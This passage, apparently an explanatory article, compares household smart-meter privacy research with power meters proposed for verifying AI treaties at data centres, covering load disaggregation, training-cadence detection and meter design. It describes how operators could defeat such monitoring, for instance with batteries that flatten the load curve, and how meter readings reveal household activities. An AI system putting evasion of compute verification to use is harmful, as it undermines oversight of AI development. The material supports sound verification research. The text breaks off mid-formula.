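# Smart-meter privacy research as a precedent for power monitoring of AI facilities

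## Why compare an AI treaty's power meter with a household smart meter?

A smart meter records a building's electricity consumption at short intervals and sends the readings to the utility that sells the electricity. Utilities use the readings to charge different prices at different times of day and to spot faults and theft. The readings also show a good deal about what people in the building are doing. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how much an electricity meter can reveal, and they later began studying what a household can do about it.

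Under several proposals for international agreements on AI, inspectors would install a similar device at data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which companies develop and run AI models. They would use measurements of the electricity going in to check what kind of computing happens inside. This device is a *treaty power meter* if the *operator*, the party running the site, cannot alter it unnoticed. The *verifier* is the outside party that checks whether the operator keeps the agreement. Nobody has experience with treaty power meters, but researchers have studied smart meters for decades and much of the physics is the same, although the two cases differ in who distrusts whom and about what.

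### Power, energy and the load curve

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time, and utilities sell it by the kilowatt-hour. A 2-kilowatt kettle that boils for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, as does a 100-watt lamp left on for an hour. They look the same on a bill, but a *load curve*, which plots power against time, shows the kettle as a tall, narrow block and the lamp as a low, wide one. If the curve is detailed enough, software can separate it into individual appliances, a technique called load disaggregation or non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM).

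How much of the power curve a meter's readings show depends on two settings that are easy to confuse. The sampling rate is how often the meter takes a reading, and the *averaging window* is the period over which it averages power to produce each reading. When a smart meter sends half-hourly energy readings, the window fills the whole interval, so each reading gives the exact energy used but not how power varied within the half-hour. Boiling a kettle once in that time raises the average by 200 watts, just as leaving a 200-watt lamp on throughout would, and the reading is the same if the kettle is boiled a little later in the half-hour.

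Household smart meters in use take readings at coarse intervals. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2018) lists four models whose finest intervals range from one minute to 15 minutes. The UK specification at the time had meters send the utility one energy reading every 30 minutes, while a display inside the home could receive data every 10 seconds. Household loads are also small. Among 703 Texan homes in 2015, average hourly power was at or below 1 kilowatt 62% of the time and above 4 kilowatts only 4% of the time.

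### Training and inference

The AI models these agreements concern are very large collections of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Computers process a batch of data, work out how each number should change to improve the result, adjust them all slightly, and repeat. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

Training and inference can run on the same chips, but their power use follows different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second, and its rate is called the *training cadence*. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software rearranges the work at every step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026)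 built a detector based on this difference and tested it on simulated power readings.

An ordinary smart meter could not supply the data for it. A meter that averages over a window of $\tau$ seconds multiplies the size of a swing that repeats $f$ times a second by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|.$$

Averaging power over half-second windows leaves 64% of a swing that repeats once a second. One-second windows remove it entirely, because each contains exactly one full cycle and every reading comes out the same. Fifteen-minute windows leave less than 0.04% of any swing near that rate. Slow sampling can also mislead the verifier about how often a swing repeats. At one reading a second, a cycle that repeats 0.9 times a second appears to repeat only once every ten seconds. In the simulations, the detector needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than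 half a second.

An agreement would limit training and leave inference alone mostly because training is where new and more capable models come from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes among its example goals a check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, partly because people sometimes use the size of a run as a proxy for its risk.

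The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit further training of existing models beyond $10^{23}$ operations but would not stop people from using them. A ban on large modifications is feasible, but a ban on use is not, because developers have already released many of these models for anyone to download. Monitoring under the draft starts at $10^{22}$ operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This line between training and use may not last. Scher and Thiergart expected that later agreements might have to concentrate on inference (running a model), or on the extra training that developers give a model after the main run.

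### What the meter would be for, and where it would sit

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include power meters in a larger verification scheme. The operator confidentially declares what computing it has done, and the verifier checks samples of the declared work by re-running them on machines that both sides trust. Re-running declared work can't reveal work that the operator left out, so the verifier also uses what the paper calls compute accounting, which means estimating the site's total computing and checking that the declared work adds up to roughly that amount.

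A verifier could use a power meter to check a facility's declared work in several ways. It could count the hours during which chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared work would have needed if run efficiently. It could try to convert energy into a number of operations. Or it could compare the shape of the load curve with the shape the declared work should produce. In the proposed scheme, sorting work into "training" and "inference" by its power draw is a useful supplement, but it is too coarse for rules that forbid some kinds of training and allow others.

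A facility's total energy use is a poor guide to how much computing it has done, because the energy per operation depends on things the operator controls, such as the chip's voltage and the format in which it stores numbers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a perfect meter would fail to rule out. Their worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format.) That bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the tightest extra restrictions they considered, which go well beyond reading a meter, the bound fell to 0.059. A verifier would therefore learn rather little from a total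 like the one on an electricity bill, and has good reason to want the load curve.

What a power meter measures depends on where it is installed. A few standard electricity meters might be enough on the cable that feeds the whole site, according to Baker and colleagues, but their readings also include the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. The verifier has to estimate that power and subtract it, which adds error. A meter on the unit that distributes power to a server or a rack (a cabinet of servers) picks up less of this other power use. Metering each chip is the most precise option but takes the most work, since it may mean redesigning servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

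A clamp around a cable is a relatively noninvasive way to measure power. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson and colleagues (2026) attached a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second. The household meter in the UK specification sends one every half hour. For a real agreement, Kimpson and colleagues expect a meter at the rack or the site's input, taking around ten readings a second. Anything the operator installs between the chips and that meter, including batteries, can change the power curve before the verifier measures it.

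In both of these detection studies, the verifier owns the meter and the operator cannot interfere with it. Baker and colleagues worry more about the risk to the operator, because a sensor that one state installs in another's data centre could contain hidden parts for espionage or sabotage. They suggest a simple, open design that all parties vet and use. The operator could take apart a random sample of the devices, and the verifier would rely on casings that would show any tampering. Inspectors might read the logs on site, under the operator's supervision, so that no data stream leaves the building.

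No AI treaty in force requires such a meter. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for agreements and how to verify them. Five list power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities, and four list external devices, including power sensors, for checking the chips in known ones. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their scheme have yet to be built or seriously tested. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring how the two countries could cooperate on verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

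Existing smart meters could, however, do some of the monitoring. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asked whether data from the US electricity grid could expose undeclared AI sites. An American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average. A site with 16 H100 chips, the largest that could go unregistered under the MIRI draft, would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling. Most of the analysis needs only readings every 15 minutes or every hour, which about 85% of commercial meters in the US already collect.

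Utilities have run this kind of search before. Sacramento's utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave the lists to the police. Such a search wouldn't directly detect a site that shares a meter with a much larger business. It also looks for undeclared sites, whereas a treaty power meter is meant to help determine what the chips are doing at a known site.

### What each side is entitled to know

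To bill a household correctly, the utility needs the energy used in each price period. The family wants to keep private when people are home, when they sleep and what they switch on, and most of that shows in the shape of the power curve. Encryption alone doesn't separate the billing data from the private information, as Giaconi and colleagues explain, because the utility is both the rightful recipient of the data and the party that might snoop. But a protection that blurs the curve and preserves the totals separates them fairly cleanly and gives both sides what they need. The family can hide when it boils the kettle without wronging anyone, and it can cheat only on the totals, which is ordinary theft of electricity.

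A treaty verifier, by contrast, needs to know whether undeclared training is running. The shape of the power curve contains that information, along with everything the operator may fairly want to keep private. Giaconi and colleagues observed that competitors can learn about the state of a business from its data centre's load curve. The curve may also reveal technical secrets. Kimpson and colleagues note in their work on hidden computing that researchers have reconstructed parts of a model's design from other physical traces of computing, such as a chip's magnetic emissions. States have refused verification methods that put their security secrets at risk, so they might never sign an agreement that ignored these concerns.

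The same protection can therefore be useful in one setting and harmful in the other. A battery big enough to flatten the load curve completely solves the privacy problem in a home, and the bill stays correct because the meter still records the energy the house takes from the grid. At a data centre, such a battery would erase the training cadence along with every other pattern in the load. Kimpson and colleagues concede that their detector has this weakness and leave the case out of their model. Installing the battery would not prove bad faith, since operators already have engineering reasons to smooth the power swings from training, which cause problems for the grid. A verifier who saw a flat load could not tell an operator who runs only declared inference from one who trains in secret and knows exactly what the detector looks for.

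Any protection borrowed from the household literature therefore has to pass two tests.

- **The secrecy test: does it keep legitimate secrets?** It does if the verifier, putting together everything it receives and everything it already knows, learns little beyond the answer to the agreed question.
- **The verification test: does it leave the treaty's question answerable?** It does if undeclared training still produces readings that the verifier can tell apart from those of permitted work, even when the operator knows the method and plans around it.

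A detector must tell violations from permitted activity with a tolerable rate of false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of five-minute observations would flag a compliant site about three times a day.

A single monthly total of electricity use easily passes the secrecy test but fails the verification test. A live feed of 20 readings a second passes the verification test, since in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations it exposed at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, but it fails the secrecy test because it would also reveal the rest of the power curve. Household researchers judged their methods on secrecy, and on how much money they cost or how much data useful to the grid was lost, so even an excellent score on those measures doesn't show whether a method would pass the verification test.

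## What can be learned from a household's meter readings?

Whether a protection hides anything depends on what the unprotected readings would have revealed. Researchers have studied household readings taken at intervals from a fraction of a second to a week or longer. Much of this work uses load disaggregation to separate a home's total power use into that of individual appliances. Other studies infer facts about the household directly from the total, such as how many people live there or which film they are watching.

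### From one total to many appliances

A meter at the edge of a house records the sum of everything running inside. Rafiq, Manandhar and colleagues (2024), in *A review of current methods and challenges*, write this as

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} Y_i(t) + e(t),$$

where $X(t)$ is the total power at time $t$, $Y_i(t)$ is the power drawn by appliance $i$, $K$ is the number of appliances, and $e(t)$ is noise, which includes any device the model leaves out. Going from the appliances to the total is simple addition. Disaggregation goes the other way, and a single reading is never enough for it. A house with 20 appliances that are each either on or off has $2^{20}$ possible states, a little over a million, and many of them produce almost the same total. The useful information is in how the total changes over time.

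George Hart, an engineer who started this line of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built his method on those changes. American utilities wanted to know how much electricity fridges, water heaters and other appliances used, but they had to wire a sensor to each one to find out. The Electric Power Research Institute paid for an alternative, and Hart reported on it in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (1984). Researchers usually cite a later article, Hart (1992), *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring*.

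Most household appliances switch on and off abruptly, and each changes the home's total power draw by a characteristic amount. Hart's online overview, also called *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, gives the example of a fridge that raises the total by 250 watts when it starts and lowers it by the same amount when it stops. The fridge also draws 200 units of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and a device without being used up. Motors draw a lot of reactive power and simple heaters draw almost none, so their readings can differ even when they use the same number of watts.

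Norford and colleagues (1992), in *Non-Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring*, describe how a working version of the monitor went from readings to named appliances.

1. It measured real and reactive power once a second and looked for steps. Power counted as steady when three readings in a row agreed within a tolerance, so the monitor ignored the brief surge of a starting motor and recorded only the difference between one steady level and the next.
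2. Software grouped steps of similar size. All the times a water heater switched on should end up in one group, and all the times it switched off in another.
3. The software paired each "on" group with the "off" group that matched it in size and number of events. Within a pair, on and off should alternate. Two "ons" in a row meant that the monitor had missed something, often because two appliances had switched at nearly the same moment, and the software searched the record of combined steps for the missing event.
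4. The researchers named each pair by comparing it with a list of known appliances. They used its power, its voltage, its reactive power and its rhythm. An electric stove burner, for instance, cycles on and off within seconds, while a clothes dryer's heating element takes minutes.

The team tested the monitor in four houses in the northeastern United States in 1987 and 1988, with separate meters on individual appliances as a check. It found all 25 metered appliances but tracked some much better than others. For one water heater, only two out of 117 switching events were out of sequence. It tracked electric stoves poorly because their burners cycled too fast for a monitor that needed three seconds of steady power. A single missed event could also cause a large error. In one house, the monitor missed a dryer switching off one evening and switching on the next day, so it showed the dryer running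 all night.

### A worked example

Suppose a house has a fridge that draws 150 watts, a heater that draws 1,850 and a kettle that draws 2,000, plus devices that are always on and draw about 100 watts in total. The meter takes an instantaneous reading once a minute.

| Reading | Power (W) | Change (W) | What could have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | – | – |
| 2 | 2,104 | +2,002 | kettle on, or heater and fridge both on |
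| 3 | 2,098 | −6 | nothing (noise) |
| 4 | 251 | −1,847 | heater off, or kettle off and fridge on |
| 5 | 248 | −3 | nothing (noise) |
| 6 | 2,253 | +2,005 | kettle on |
| 7 | 2,247 | −6 | nothing (noise) |
| 8 | 249 | −1,998 | kettle off |

The last four readings are easy to interpret. The fridge is already running by reading 5, so the jump at reading 6 can only be the kettle. An almost identical jump at reading 2 is ambiguous, even with the drop at reading 4. Either the heater and the fridge came on together at reading 2 and the heater went off at reading 4, or the kettle came on at reading 2 and went off at reading 4 in the same minute that the fridge started. Both explanations require two appliances to switch in the same minute, and both leave the fridge running, so the later readings fit them equally well.

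Reactive power would distinguish the two histories, because it would jump when the fridge's motor started, at reading 2 in one history and at reading 4 in the other. Without reactive power readings, the best clue is how long the appliance runs, since people boil a kettle for a couple of minutes but rarely run a heater for so short a time.

### Hidden Markov models and neural networks

A hidden Markov model gives each appliance a few states, such as off and on. Each state has a typical power and a probability of changing to another state between readings. The states are hidden because the meter records only the household's total power, so an algorithm looks for the sequence of states that best explains the whole series of totals.

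In the example, suppose a running kettle has a one-in-three chance of switching off between one reading and the next, and a running heater has a one-in-60 chance. The probability of staying on for one more reading and then switching off is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.22$ for the kettle and $\frac{59}{60} \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 0.016$ for the heater. If nothing else favours either history, the kettle is about 14 times as likely.

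Rafiq and colleagues note that these models need long training periods, a lot of computation, and expert knowledge to set the starting values for each appliance. They also perform poorly on appliances that stay in one state for a long time.

Neural networks replace the hand-built description of each appliance with training on data from homes where researchers have metered the appliances both separately and together. During training, the network estimates one appliance's power from a series of total readings, then adjusts itself to reduce the error. One of the networks in Schirmer and Mporas, *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents’ Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, takes 64 readings of the total, passes them through five layers that pick out patterns, and outputs a single power estimate. Such a network can learn the full shape of a washing cycle, which Hart's method would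 detect as a handful of separate steps. Its performance also depends heavily on the homes it was trained on.

### What totals, daily and half-hourly readings reveal

A monthly total has no steps to detect, but it can still be revealing in combination with something else. Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Danezis, in *SoK*, recount that West German police in the 1970s looked through utility records for customers who used little electricity and paid in cash. They found the safe house of Rolf Heissler, a member of the Red Army Faction, a militant group. (The practice was ruled illegal at the time.)

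*The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence on coarse readings. The researchers collected a year of 15-minute readings from 1,589 suburban households in Upper Austria, 1,208 of which had usable data. They gave a classifier, a program trained to sort cases into categories, one arbitrary week of readings from a household that was not in its training data. They used it to predict the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two people lived there, whether the home was larger than 100 square metres and whether it had a swimming pool. They then repeated the test with progressively coarser readings, up to a single total for the week.

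The answers were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. For identifying households of more than two people, the score was 0.57 with 15-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. For identifying heat-pump heating, apartments and large homes, it fell from about 0.65 to about 0.36 as the readings became coarser. Most of the loss came between two-hourly and daily readings. The score changed little between 15-minute and hourly readings, or between daily and weekly ones.

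Switching from 15-minute to hourly readings gives a household very little privacy about facts such as the size of its home. Large homes use more electricity in every week of the year, and averaging over time doesn't hide that. Swimming pools are harder to detect in coarse data because detection relies partly on the pump's daily pattern. *Detecting swimming pools in 15 minute load data* (Burkhart, Unterweger and colleagues, 2018) found that coarsening the readings to eight hours made its detector miss more pools, but about the same share of the households it flagged did have one.

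None of these scores would justify confidence about a particular family, but they are good enough for sorting thousands of customers, which is what an advertiser or an insurer would want. Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), a team that includes researchers at the French utility EDF, worked on detecting which appliances a customer owns from half-hourly readings, so that the company could give more personal recommendations (*Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*). Detecting ownership is easier than detecting use, because the program can draw on many days of readings and doesn't have to identify when anyone switched the appliance on.

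Most disaggregation of meter readings into individual appliances begins with edge detection, a search for steps in power use. Eibl and Engel (2015) showed in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy* that edge detection starts to miss uses of an appliance once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance is on.

The same threshold applies to a meter that averages power over each interval. If an appliance runs for at least twice the interval, at least one interval falls entirely within the run, no matter when the run starts, and that reading shows the appliance's full power. A shorter run may straddle two intervals, so that both readings show less than full power.

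By this rule, a meter must take readings at least every 90 seconds to catch every use of a kettle that boils for three minutes. The water heater that Norford and colleagues monitored usually ran for about 12 minutes, so it would need readings every six minutes. A dryer that runs for 75 minutes would still show up in half-hourly data. Asghar, Dán and colleagues report in *Smart Meter Data Privacy* that metering systems in most countries record about every 15 minutes, which is often enough to follow long-running appliances but not most kitchen activity.

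Coarse readings may also help someone work out when a home is empty. Schirmer and Mporas used half-hourly data from 700 London households to forecast each home's consumption up to a day ahead. With only the home's own history, the error rose to 5% for forecasts more than 20 hours ahead. Adding data from other households, or social and economic information about the residents, kept it below 2%. Schirmer and Mporas suggest that low forecast consumption could indicate when a home will be empty. However, the error figures are for electricity use rather than occupancy, and consumption can also be low when residents are asleep.

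### What readings every minute or every second reveal

Readings taken every few seconds can show what people do from hour to hour. In *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter*, Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues (2010) recorded the total power of three homes every second for two months. They deliberately gave their software no library of appliances. A standard clustering algorithm divided each record into segments of similar power and grouped similar segments together. The researchers then noted how long each segment lasted and how much the power changed at its start.

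Next the team removed from the data the appliances that run by themselves. They identified these from quiet periods, when anything still switching on and off was probably automatic. During one absence, a dehumidifier ran for two hours out of every four and an air circulator for 20 minutes of every hour. Most of the remaining activity came from people. For one home, the team charted when someone was in on each day of a month.

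Residents kept a diary of every switch and appliance for at least three days so that the researchers could label the segments. In the record of one breakfast, the researchers could distinguish a stove, a coffee maker, a toaster and two computer screens. When they reduced the same record to one reading every 30 seconds, they could learn little about the individual appliances.

That is stricter than Eibl and Engel's threshold might suggest, since a coffee maker usually runs for more than a minute. Their threshold is how frequent readings must be to show a single appliance's full power. At breakfast several appliances overlap, and to tell them apart, software also needs a stretch of steady power between each time an appliance switches on or off. Readings every minute are therefore likely to work much better in a quiet house than in a busy one.

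Molina-Markham and colleagues listed other questions that they thought someone could answer with such data, including whether a person on sick leave was at home (with readings every minute to every hour) and whether a child was alone in the house (every second to every minute). These intervals are the researchers' judgements. Their experiment shows that ordinary statistical tools can extract a daily routine, but they report no error rates, and a few days of diaries from three homes could not have supported precise ones.

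Power data can capture events that nobody set out to record. During the study, someone broke into a researcher's car, and the power data showed exactly when the motion-activated lights in his carport came on.

Hart warned about the privacy risks of his own invention in a 1989 paper, *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*. By then his prototype had run in three homes, where it reported 75% to 90% of the on and off events of the appliances it had identified. That was enough to show that one resident regularly showered at noon, which the residents confirmed. In another home, the monitor revealed when someone had made the heated water bed, because the heater ran for shorter periods when the blankets were on. Most of the engineers Hart spoke to saw no danger, but he thought that police might use the method to check alibis or find a dissident's printing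 press, and that burglars might use it to choose when to break in.

Meters that sample much faster than household ones can tell more devices apart. Rafiq and colleagues reproduce an earlier estimate of how many.

| Readings | What software can identify |
|---|---|
| every 15 minutes to every 8 hours | constant load versus variable load |
| every second to every minute | fewer than 10 types of appliance, such as fridges and heaters |
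| 10,000 to 15,000 a second | 20 to 40 types, including toasters and computers |
| more than a million a second | 40 to 100 individual appliances, even two different lights |

At the fastest rates, the software uses the fine ripples that each device's circuitry adds to the current. The estimate covers only appliance identification, so the top row doesn't indicate what else can be learned from coarse readings. The Austrian results show that these readings reveal a fair amount about the people in the house.

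### Recognising a film from its power use

The best-known household experiment did not split the load into appliances at all. Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues (2012), in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles*, asked whether a smart meter could show what people were watching on television. They used a commercial meter in a private German home that took a reading every two seconds. (Asghar and colleagues give the interval as half a second, apparently a misreading of the sampling rate of 0.5 per second.)

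Many flat-screen televisions of the time dimmed their backlight in dark scenes, so power followed the brightness of the picture. On the main test set, a white screen drew about 70 watts more than a black one. The researchers showed it a series of grey screens and found that power rose with brightness up to a certain level, $b_{\min}$, and then stayed flat. They therefore predicted the relative power for a frame of brightness $b$ as

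$$m = \min\left(1, \frac{b}{b_{\min}}\right).$$

Averaging this over the 50 or so frames in two seconds gave a predicted meter reading, and repeating it for a whole film gave a predicted load curve. The program cut that curve into five-minute chunks, slid each one along the household's readings, and flagged a possible match wherever the correlation exceeded 0.85.

With only lights and standby devices on in the background, the first five minutes of two films and a television episode correlated with the measured power at 0.94, 0.98 and 0.93. Finding the right film in a collection was harder, because a dark scene followed by a bright one looks much like someone switching on a lamp. To deal with this, the researchers added a filter that threw out chunks in which more than half the values sat at two levels. They write that the best settings identified 11 of 12 chunks in a test, with one false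 match, but their results table lists eight identified and no false matches for the same settings.

The team then ran the program, with a library of 653 films and programmes, on full days of readings from a home where four people were using their appliances as usual. It produced 35.5 false matches a day. A day contains 43,200 two-second readings, and the program compared every chunk of every film with them at each possible starting point, so even a very small error rate produced many false matches. Requiring two chunks of the same film to match removed the false matches caused by other appliances. But the number of false matches should grow roughly in proportion to the library, and the researchers acknowledged that searching every film ever made could be much harder.

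The method also depended on the screen and the programme. Of six televisions, one showed no usable link between picture and power, and two others had a power difference of only 1.5 to 3 watts between light and dark scenes, which other appliances would easily mask. Recorded news and talk shows were difficult or impossible to identify because their brightness barely changes. Live television was easier to identify because there are only a few dozen stations and the broadcast schedule fixes exactly when each scene should appear.

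*Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation* (2020) identified which of 20 live channels was being watched with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The background noise came from measurements of real British homes with many appliances running. But the study made the task easier by assuming that no more than one television was on and that there was no delay between the household's recording and the reference signal.

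In both experiments the observer had a list of candidates and could predict how each would affect the readings. Picking from such a list requires much less information than working out an unknown household's activity from scratch. A verifier with an operator's declaration would be in a similar position if the declared computing had a load curve as predictable as a film's, because the declaration would provide the candidate and the time to look for it. An observer searching for undeclared work would not have this information.

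### Small loads, unfamiliar homes and flattering scores

Some appliances are hard to find at any household reading rate. Hart sorted appliances into three classes: those that are either on or off, those with several distinct settings, such as washing machines, and those whose power varies continuously, such as dimmers and variable-speed tools. His method works best for on-off devices, and he later extended it to machines with several settings. Continuously variable devices produce no clear steps in power. He also listed low-power appliances and appliances that never switch off among those the method could not detect.

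Appliances are harder to tell apart when there are more of them, because more combinations produce the same step in power and more switches happen at almost the same time. Electronic power supplies add another difficulty, especially for computers. Norford and colleagues pointed out that manufacturers can design these supplies to draw current as a plain heater does, which removes the reactive power that would otherwise distinguish them from one.

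How well the software works also depends heavily on which home it learned from. Rafiq and colleagues call performance on unseen data a key challenge for the field. Two fridges may draw different amounts of power and run on different cycles, and a new home may contain devices that were in none of the training homes.

High scores often come from testing a model on the same home it was trained on. Schirmer and Mporas reported that their networks identified whether appliances were on or off with an average accuracy of about 97%. They trained the networks on the first half of the data from one American house and tested them on the second half, so both halves covered the same appliances, used by the same people. The result is relevant to an observer who has somehow obtained separate measurements of each appliance in the target's home, but it is much weaker evidence of what an observer could learn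 about a home without them.

Accuracy can mislead even when the test is fair. A kettle that runs for 12 minutes a day is off 99.2% of the time, so a program that always answers "off" is 99.2% accurate but never detects the kettle running. The F1 score, a common alternative, combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of real cases found. It reveals the kettle program's failure, but it can mislead when almost every case is positive. In the Austrian data, 1,188 of the 1,208 households owned a computer. A program that answered "yes" every time would have an accuracy of 98.3% and an F1 score of 99.2%.

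The Matthews coefficient that Radovanovic and colleagues used avoids both traps. It is

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers. A program that gives the same answer every time makes the top line zero, and by convention it scores zero however common that answer is.

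The score of 0.57 for telling larger households from smaller ones was obtained with this stricter measure and on households new to the classifier. It is therefore much better evidence of what an outsider could learn than the 97% for appliances, though it looks modest by comparison. Newer techniques did little to raise it. Radovanovic and colleagues compared 35 hand-designed features, such as minimum load and evening consumption, with features that a neural network learned, and the hand-designed ones did about as well. This suggests that, at intervals of 15 minutes or more, the readings limit the observer more than the software does.

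## What does the power drawn by AI hardware reveal?

A household meter that takes readings every 15 minutes can still help identify a large home or a heat pump. At a data centre, the same meter would miss the training cadence, the pattern that best separates AI training from other work. What power readings reveal about computing therefore depends on how often the meter takes them and how close it is to the chips. Three studies from 2026 tested whether power readings can show that training is under way. One used a probe on a single chip's power cable, another used power readings reported by the chips themselves, and the third used simulated readings from a whole site.

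### Why training has a rhythm

In each training cycle, a chip runs its share of the batch through the model (the forward pass), then calculates how the model's numbers should change (the backward pass). Both steps keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, so it draws close to full power. While the chips exchange results, most of the arithmetic units are idle, and power falls.

*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that every chip has to wait for the exchange, so the power drawn by thousands of chips rises and falls together instead of averaging out. Estimates of how far it falls vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing these swings, gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, a fall of 80%. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*,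 assumed an average fall of about 30%. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second (hertz, or Hz), and computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

The pace of training also drifts, because each step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes. One overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. In their work on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues cite reports of such faults cutting training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

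Inference also proceeds in steps, because a chatbot generates its reply one piece at a time, but the length of a step changes as requests come and go. New prompts add short bursts of work. Separate copies of the model aren't synchronized, so their fluctuations partly cancel in the total. Power therefore varies a lot, but not at a steady rate.

Utilities have measured this kind of rhythm outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the American utility Dominion Energy noticed power swings at a data centre after a power line failed and at first mistook them for an instability in the grid. A year of measurements showed a computing load cycling at about 0.40 Hz. That is slower than the range Ko and Zhu assumed for large training runs but within the 0.3 to 0.7 Hz they assumed for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts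 a finished model to a particular use.

Mishra, Jones and Vanfretti (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, also used Dominion's measurements and found that the power pattern of an AI training site changes abruptly every few days. The rhythm is therefore strong enough to measure from the grid, but a detector can't assume it stays the same for a whole run.

### Evidence from single chips

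In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI activities, including an idle chip.

The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It used 30 features of the signal, none of which depended on how much power the chip drew overall, to classify whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether that work was training or inference. On models that were absent from its training data, it chose the right class 97% of the time. Training accounted for 510 of the recordings, so always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

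The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, when the chip applies the calculated changes to the model's weights. Inference has no such step. The dip probably occurs because the speed of the chip's memory limits the update, leaving the arithmetic units with little to do.

The classifier's 97% score is more convincing than the household scores from software trained and tested in the same home, because it was tested on models that weren't in its training data. But every recording came from the same chip, so the study doesn't show how well the classifier would work on another.

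Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings also reveal little about the once-a-second rhythm, because the probe doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 Hz and a chip that trains alone never has to stop and exchange results with others. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, the rhythm changed its power by only a few watts out of about 370. Most of the useful signal in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings lay below 20,000 Hz, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the results. That still leaves about 39,000 readings a second, thousands of times as many as a site meter would take.

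Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used much slower data. They took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips keep of their own activity, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%, so the signs of training seem to carry over between chip models.

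A power meter read once a second might not do as well, because power was only one of the nine counters. A meter on a cable doesn't measure others such as temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip was and how much data it exchanged with the rest of the computer.

The counters also come from the operator's own machines, so an operator who controls the software could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power counter on a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug, but their result depends on future hardware that would protect the readings from tampering. A treaty power meter avoids that problem because it belongs to the verifier.

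### Finding a drifting rhythm at a site meter

Kimpson and colleagues asked what such a meter could detect if it measured a whole site. No suitable measurements were public, so they simulated some. They added the slow drift to Ko and Zhu's model of training and built their own model of inference.

A large training run dominated the site in one set of simulations, and inference took its place in the other. Both sites also ran eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which together had a tenth of the peak power, so the detector had to find a dominant rhythm among weaker ones.

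It works on five minutes of readings at a time.

1. It cuts the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the power swings at 23 rates between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A rate that stands out from its neighbours gets a high score, and an overall rise in power makes no difference.
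4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one rate in each. Every move to a neighbouring rate costs one point.

If $L_{k,j}$ is the score of rate $k$ in frame $j$, and $N$ is the number of frames, the final score is

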